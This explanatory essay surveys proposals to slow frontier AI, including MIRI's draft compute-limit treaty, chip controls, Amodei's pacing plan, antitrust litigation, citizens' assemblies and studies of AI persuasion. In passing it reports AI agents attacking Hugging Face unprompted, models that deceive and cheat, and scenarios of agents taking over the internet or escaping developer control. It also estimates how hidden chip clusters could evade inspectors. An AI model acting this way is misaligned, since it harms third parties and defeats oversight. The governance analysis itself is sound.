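The case for slowing or stopping development doesn't require certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. But the 10% is a judgement, and most researchers may not share it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms people at everything.

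Scher and colleagues argue for stopping well before models become dangerous, for two reasons. No method reliably predicts when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a plan to stop at the last safe moment could miss it. And once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new models.

Many people outside MIRI also want a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI. The statement did not specify who would judge whether the two conditions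 were met or how anyone would enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to show what such a ban could look like.

### What the draft agreement would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and planned computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
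| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

The last rule covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the published weights, but the rule would stop people from making large changes to them.

The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had. People could still run existing models, and the coalition could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine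 and self-driving cars, even above the limit.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies would still own their chips. Each government would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would still count until the coalition certified that they had been destroyed.

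An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would set policy by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would track chips and maintain a list of approved training techniques. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

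The vetoes reassure each government that the other cannot use the agreement against it. But either government could also refuse to lower a threshold that better algorithms had made too high. Every other country would be bound by limits that these two governments had set, unless they invited it onto the council. A country that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and coalition members could go further and disrupt its project.

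### How long an undeclared cluster would need

The limits on clusters and on training fit together. If a cluster has *n* chips and each performs *r* useful operations per second, a training run of *C* operations takes

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *r*).

Suppose each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest cluster anyone could leave undeclared has 16 chips, so it would perform 6.4×10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Ten times as much computation would take ten times as long.

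| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips at 4×10¹⁴ operations per second | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 16 chips on the draft's own assumptions | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 hidden chips at 4×10¹⁴ operations per second | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume the chip does less precise 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which is about two and a half times as fast. On either assumption, someone with a legal, undeclared cluster could secretly train a model that requires approval, but would need years to train a banned one.

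A government that broke the cluster rule could go much faster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. A thousand chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and could reach the banned level in a month. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether inspectors and spies could find hidden sites of a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

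### Better algorithms and limits on research

A fixed limit on computation also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after *y* years a run of *C* operations produces a model as capable as one that needs *C* × 3^*y* today. The threshold for a ban is 100 times the threshold for monitoring, and 3^*y* reaches 100 after about 4.2 years. By then, an undeclared 16-chip cluster could produce in 18 days a model as capable as one that would need a banned run today.

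A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

The draft would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that without a ban, governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers.

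That estimate counts only people. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and under the draft, companies could keep running existing models. An inspector would then need to know what thousands of AI agents were working on, as well as a few thousand scientists. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control not only the training of models but also the running of them, which their draft mostly leaves alone. They thought the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warned that the technical situation could get worse. A halt that began now would probably have to restrict how companies use their strongest existing models.

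### Aguirre's controls on chips

Chips themselves could enforce some of those restrictions. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Unlike uranium, though, chips can have built-in controls on their use. Modern phones already block unapproved operating systems, and owners can disable a stolen phone. Similar features could make an AI chip work only in certain places, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster.

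Chips could also meter computation. A regulator would license a chip for a certain number of operations, after which the chip would need a new licence to continue. If the regulator withheld one, the model would stop. This would work for running models as well as training them, so it could fill the main gap in MIRI's draft.

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would prohibit less than MIRI. He wants an international ban mainly on runaway progress to superintelligence, since a developer could escape a national ban by moving abroad. He also wants strong institutions to manage the risks of the powerful general systems that already exist.

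He expects that whoever builds AGI will lose control to it instead of gaining power. A government that believed this would have no reason to race, since it would gain nothing by winning. But leaders who expect to keep control of their AGI will still see an advantage in building it first.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop locks that could resist a capable government afraid of being caught. Until then they would rely on inspectors with physical access. The locks would also let whoever issues the licences shut down much of the world's AI, so somebody would have to guard against abuse of that power.

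### The call for a slower pace

The proposal from the AI companies, which began with their staff, is much weaker than either of these. The think tank IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's test agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

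Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly, and an extra year or two could make AI much safer.

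His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic has since done with METR.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

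Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that three of Amodei's rivals endorsed the essay the same day, Elon Musk within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. But Berkowitz doubts that the four had agreed on what "slow" meant, and Amodei's three steps don't include a maximum speed.

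The second step works only while American companies are ahead. Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious national security risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the lead is still about that long, democracies could safely slow down by at most half the minimum Amodei wants. Any further delay would require China to slow down too, and proof that it had.

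Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, Americans might not be able to control it either. If Bauschard is right, democracies could slow down enough to fall somewhat behind China without disaster.

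MIRI's draft includes China from the start, which avoids the problem of rivals who continue development. But getting the US and Chinese governments to agree is difficult, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with small steps to build confidence, as arms control did. IFP similarly wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

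In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He now wants legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He disagrees with MIRI mainly about whether a year or two of extra research would be enough; Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be.

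### Washington's refusal and the antitrust lawsuit

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. Garekar thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious accident because Congress is divided.

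David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Each company could have slowed down that day, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so Amodei wanted the companies to act together.

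American antitrust law makes this difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to improve products more slowly could look like a deal to raise prices. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the safety talks, not join them. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies couldn't get such a waiver in Europe, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

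According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the leading AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. This would go much further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

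On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

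The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk.

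A court may decide that praising a rival's essay isn't an agreement. Lehane's statement could be more damaging, depending on what the joint work involved. Whatever the outcome, the case gives companies a reason not to discuss a slowdown with one another, or even ask whether they may.

A slowdown could also help the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow. Even if Amodei is sincere, the agreement could still protect his company's lead. The cartel objection is much weaker against limits that governments impose, such as Senator Sanders's proposed ban or MIRI's treaty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

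### What a long halt would cost, and how it would end

A halt would delay any benefits from superintelligence. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's models and develop specialised ones for medicine, but they accept that the world would lose some benefits.

Whether a halt is worth the lives lost to delay depends on how much it reduces the danger and how long it lasts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, so that 30 million more people die for each year of delay. A halt that lowered the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points would save, on average, 820 million of the 8.2 billion people alive, which would justify up to 27 years of delay. If it lowered the chance by only one point, the limit would be less than three years. This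 calculation leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and including them would favour a much longer halt.

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it when:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI.
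- A cautious project under global monitoring is ready to do the work.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place even after most experts thought it safe to continue development.

The first two conditions may also be hard to meet during a ban, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems they are not allowed to build. Amodei's point about bacteria applies here. If alignment research needs models close to the dangerous ones, a long halt might stop it. However, researchers would still have plenty to study in existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations.

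Another objection is that a short pause would be enough if AI systems did the alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because the first systems able to do this research would have to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful work out of them without trusting them. A more capable system would be more likely to solve the problem but more dangerous to build.

A government that tracks chips and questions scientists for decades could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They want multilateral controls and narrow legal powers to limit abuse. They also accept that the agreement might fail before anyone solves alignment. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between trusting the ban and abandoning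 it to build superintelligence themselves.

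## Letting the public decide

Under company boards, regulators, a government project or a council of two superpowers, a small number of people would choose how much danger everyone else faces. Supporters of public decision-making object to this no matter who those people are. They think the people who bear the risks of AGI should decide whether anyone builds it, how fast and for what purposes.

Those who want the public to decide argue that choosing how much risk to accept from AGI is only partly a technical matter. Experts can estimate the chance of a disaster, though not well, but they have no special knowledge of how big a chance is worth taking for earlier cures. A person with a fatal illness might accept far more risk than the healthy parent of a small child. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening"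 in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin makes the same complaint about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) compares the companies to the framers of a constitution, because people increasingly read, deliberate and decide with the help of AI.

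One reply is that the public already decides through elections. Americans elected a president who opposes slowing AI development. But voters choose a president on many issues at once, and about 96% of the people an American AGI would affect cannot vote in American elections.

### Landemore's global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

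Landemore and Tang think the race is a "stag hunt", a situation game theorists named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country can gain by racing ahead.

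A little arithmetic shows how much trust this takes. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth *S* to a company, racing alone is worth *h*, and being the only one to slow down is worth nothing. If the company has *m* rivals and expects each to keep the agreement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it should keep the agreement when

*p*^*m* × *S* > *h*.

If the slowdown is worth three times as much as racing, a company with one rival needs to be only 33% confident that the rival will slow down too, while a company with five rivals needs to be 80% confident in each.

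Landemore and Tang would raise that confidence through verification and a witness that every side believes. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but companies invite them in and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to trust their findings. As the witness, the assembly would reassure each party that the others were keeping the pace. It would not need the power to coerce them.

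This depends on the players preferring a shared slowdown to winning. President Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which suggests he would rather win. A player with that preference faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice even when everyone else can be trusted to slow down. An assembly might still change how leaders see their interests, but that is harder than acting as a witness.

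Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, had set out how a worldwide process could work in three stages:

- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
- People from many countries would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
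- Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a concluding global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. It could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

The plan provides something usable if AGI comes soon and something better if it doesn't. However, the companies would run the first stage, a consultation about their own future, which fits badly with the independence that Landemore and Tang want. Landemore concedes that the early draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions and later generations corrected them.

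### Polls, consultations, deliberation and votes

Forms of public input differ in how much participants learn and whether the results are binding.

| Method | What people do | What it produces | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Answer fixed questions in a few minutes | Percentages | Any official or company that chooses to act |
| Consultation on a model's values | Rank a model's answers, or vote on rules for it | Suggested rules | The company |
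| Deliberation on policy | Hear evidence and discuss it, often for several days | Recommendations with reasons | A government or company, unless it has promised to comply |
| Binding vote | Choose between options on a ballot | A decision with legal force | Nobody; officials have to carry it out |

In polls, most Americans favour caution about AI. Austin cites one in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted to pause AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for that position, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

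Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. The question behind the 63% figure, for example, combines a pause in research with a pause in construction, so a person who only dislikes a nearby data centre may be counted with one who fears extinction. It also leaves out how long the pause would last and what China would do in the meantime.

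### What companies did with public input

In the best-known consultation on a model's values, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote on rules or add their own. Researchers then trained a model on the results. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, found that this model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and about as capable.

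The trial changed very little in Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used to train Claude. But when Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026, Landemore writes, a small internal team drafted the new one with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. The company has also used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI, but those interviews left out everyone who avoids Claude.

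In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

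OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. This trial therefore did change a decision, but the company chose which changes to accept and was less likely to accept those that affected its highest-ranking rules. It didn't check with the participants that the new wording matched what they had meant. It had some reason to be selective, because participants judged individual answers without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would make large-scale political manipulation easier. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of feedback.

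After deciding to build a product, both companies asked the public how it should behave, but not whether to train a more capable model or how soon. A thousand people could change every rule in Claude's constitution without delaying the next version of Claude.

### Trials of deliberation

Meta has asked members of the public to discuss questions with each other instead of answering separately. Landemore reports that almost 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups in 2022 to discuss bullying in Meta's virtual reality service. In 2023 and 2024, the company held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people, on subjects such as chatbots' transparency and data retention. Landemore regards these as one-off pilots and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution.

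AI can also help a group find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts statements that the group might endorse, and a second model, trained on people's ratings, predicts which one the members will like best. The members criticise that draft, and the system revises it.

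In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards. No public body had promised to act on the statements, so the experiments changed no policy. The system is also trained to maximise approval, and people can approve of a vague statement because it avoids the hard part of the question. Using it to settle the pace of AI would also create a conflict of interest, because Google built the mediator and would be a party to the dispute.

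Taiwan's government used AI more modestly in 2024, in a deliberation on fraudulent online adverts, many of them deepfakes of celebrities. Tang explains that 44 groups of ten met at virtual tables. The AI showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each table could put forward only ideas that all ten members could accept. Later that year the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made platforms verify advertisers and share liability for fraud. This is the clearest case in which a deliberation about AI influenced a law, although Tang was the minister in charge and the government already wanted to act.

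More recent assemblies have been small or have started with other subjects. In autumn 2026 about 65 residents of Brussels began discussing responsible and sustainable digital technology in the region's fourth citizens' climate assembly. They will make recommendations to the regional government, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026), so any effect on policy is still to come. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly then being set up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026.

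### Drawing 150 or 1,000 people from humanity

A global assembly would contain a tiny fraction of the people it spoke for, so a lot depends on the draw. If a share *p* of humanity holds a view and organisers draw *n* people at random, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is largest when opinion is evenly split. The chance of drawing at least one member of a group that makes up a share *g* of humanity is 1 − (1 − *g*)^*n*. A group of 1% has about 82 million people, roughly the population of Germany.

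| | 150 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error when opinion is evenly split | ±8.0 points | ±3.1 points |
| Expected members from a 1% group | 1.5 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one such member | 78% | 99.996% |
| Chance of at least five | 2% | 97% |
| Chance that a view held by 55% of humanity fails to win a majority | About 1 in 8 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

An assembly of 150 randomly chosen people would have no members from a group the size of Germany's population more than a fifth of the time. Organisers can prevent this by reserving seats, but one or two people would then have to speak for 82 million. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions. The table makes this plausible for majority opinion. Tang would still combine an assembly with local meetings and direct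 votes, because most people would never be invited even to the largest one.

Refused invitations can distort an assembly's makeup more than chance does. If half of humanity wants to halt AGI, and those people are twice as likely as the rest to accept an invitation, two-thirds of the assembly will favour a halt. Inviting more people will not reduce this 17-point error. Organisers usually balance the volunteers by age, sex, education and region, but that helps only if opinions about AI vary with those traits.

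An assembly of 150 people drawn to match the world's population would have about 26 members from China and six from the United States, which has most of the leading AGI projects. Landemore and Tang need a witness that the US government finds credible, and an American president could easily refuse to accept one with this makeup.

### Competence and speed

Most people know little about how AI models work, but supporters of assemblies point out that juries decide complicated fraud cases after hearing from experts. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes giving the members of a public council three months of briefing before a two-year term. They would then select three AI constitutions from a pool submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Choosing between finished drafts takes less expertise than writing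 one, but the experts from government and the AI industry who prepare the briefings would gain a good deal of influence.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a narrower role. An assembly is badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, and giving its members the details could spread dangerous information. Choosing an emergency response is also difficult, because the response must be quick and still respect limits the public has accepted. Xiyue would have citizens set those limits beforehand and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. For instance, citizens could decide that any model that escapes its developer's control must be shut down, and leave engineers to establish whether one has escaped.

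This also helps with speed. France's citizens' convention on climate took about nine months. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that models can complete would become almost six times as long in that time. An assembly's decision about one particular model would come too late, but a rule about who may approve a successor would still apply. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that assemblies could also be faster, with several randomly chosen juries working in parallel on safety, the economy and rights, and each reconvening at short notice. The EU's institutions have already assembled about 2,000 randomly selected citizens in ten panels, so it is feasible to organise assemblies across a continent. None of this would be fast enough for a decision needed within hours.

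### Who counts the votes and who asks the question

Even a well-informed assembly can be unable to settle on one answer. Suppose its members have to choose between racing, slowing down and halting, and they divide into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Race | Slow | Halt |
| Cautious | Slow | Halt | Race |
| All or nothing | Halt | Race | Slow |

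The last group thinks a half-hearted slowdown would only let less careful developers take the lead. Two-thirds of the assembly prefer racing to slowing, two-thirds prefer slowing to halting, and two-thirds prefer halting to racing. Every option loses to another, so the order of the votes determines the result. If the chair first sets racing against slowing, racing wins and then loses to halting. If the chair first sets slowing against halting, slowing wins and then loses to racing. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785, and no voting rule completely avoids it.

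The rule used in Taiwan avoids such cycles because each table passes on only what everyone at it can live with, but this favours moderate options. If 10% of people could not live with a halt and nobody changed their mind, a table of ten would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of having no objectors, so about 15 of the 44 tables would pass the idea on. With 20% opposed, only about five would. Tang considers it an advantage that drastic proposals do not get past the table. People who expect the present course to lead to extinction would disagree, since continuing to race is also drastic and no table has to approve it.

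Letting AI combine the answers distorts them in a different way. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed, and they tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world. She would report results by region and have several models produce competing drafts, though a few companies would still control all the models. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, whose work appears in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, object to the further step of using AI to simulate citizens' opinions.

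The people who write the question influence the result at least as much as the people who count the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received. Similarly, asking an assembly how to make superintelligence safe implies that somebody will build it, and asking how to prevent extinction mentions only the danger. Letting members rewrite the question would reduce this problem, as would letting opposing sides choose equal numbers of expert witnesses.

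### Assemblies without power

Landemore does not expect a global AI constitution to bind anyone in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for buying chips. But the United States and its allies control most of the chips, so the United States, which has the most to lose from a slowdown, would also be the hardest country to punish. A constitution that took decades to gain influence may also come too late.

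The record of global assemblies is discouraging. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies and that Landemore has advised, criticises the global assembly on climate for producing seven broad, one-sentence statements. In one, the assembly called on all governments and people to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement, which governments had already promised to do. DemocracyNext finds it hard to identify any concrete effect.

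National assemblies have done better when politicians committed themselves in advance. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149, and the government and parliament weakened many others. According to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*, the OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021. There is therefore plenty of experience of running them, but making politicians follow their recommendations is much less common.

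A referendum on AGI would avoid that difficulty, but the United States has no national referendums. California lets voters pass laws directly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. A ballot measure could therefore bind the three leading developers, at least until they moved or Congress overrode it. But Californians are only about 0.5% of humanity, so the vote would not be representative. A global assembly would be representative, but its decisions would not be binding.

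The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and too little to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. After an assembly ends, parties, unions and campaign groups can keep pressing a government that ignores the assembly's recommendations, and can remove that government at the next election.

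### Could AI persuade the people who are meant to control it?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved participants about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved participants 8.3 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

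AI's advantage appears to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children, compared with a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. But among people surveyed again after a median of ten months, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

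Those people had agreed to a conversation that turned out to be persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

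The hidden campaign moved opinion on a hypothetical ballot question by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The campaign did have a small effect on a broader measure of attitudes. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the targeted group never encountered an argument about basic income, and those who did usually saw only a brief mention. People also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

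This is fairly reassuring for ordinary elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. An assembly on AI would be much more exposed, because its members would be discussing the subject on which a company wanted to persuade them. If they used chatbots to study the evidence, their conversations would resemble the open one. If 150 members were evenly divided and AI won over 21% of the 75 who disagreed with it, about 16 would switch sides and the vote would be 91 to 59. Members who had spent several weekends with experts would probably be harder to persuade than people with no firm view on basic income, but they would vote within days or weeks, before the effect had time to fade.

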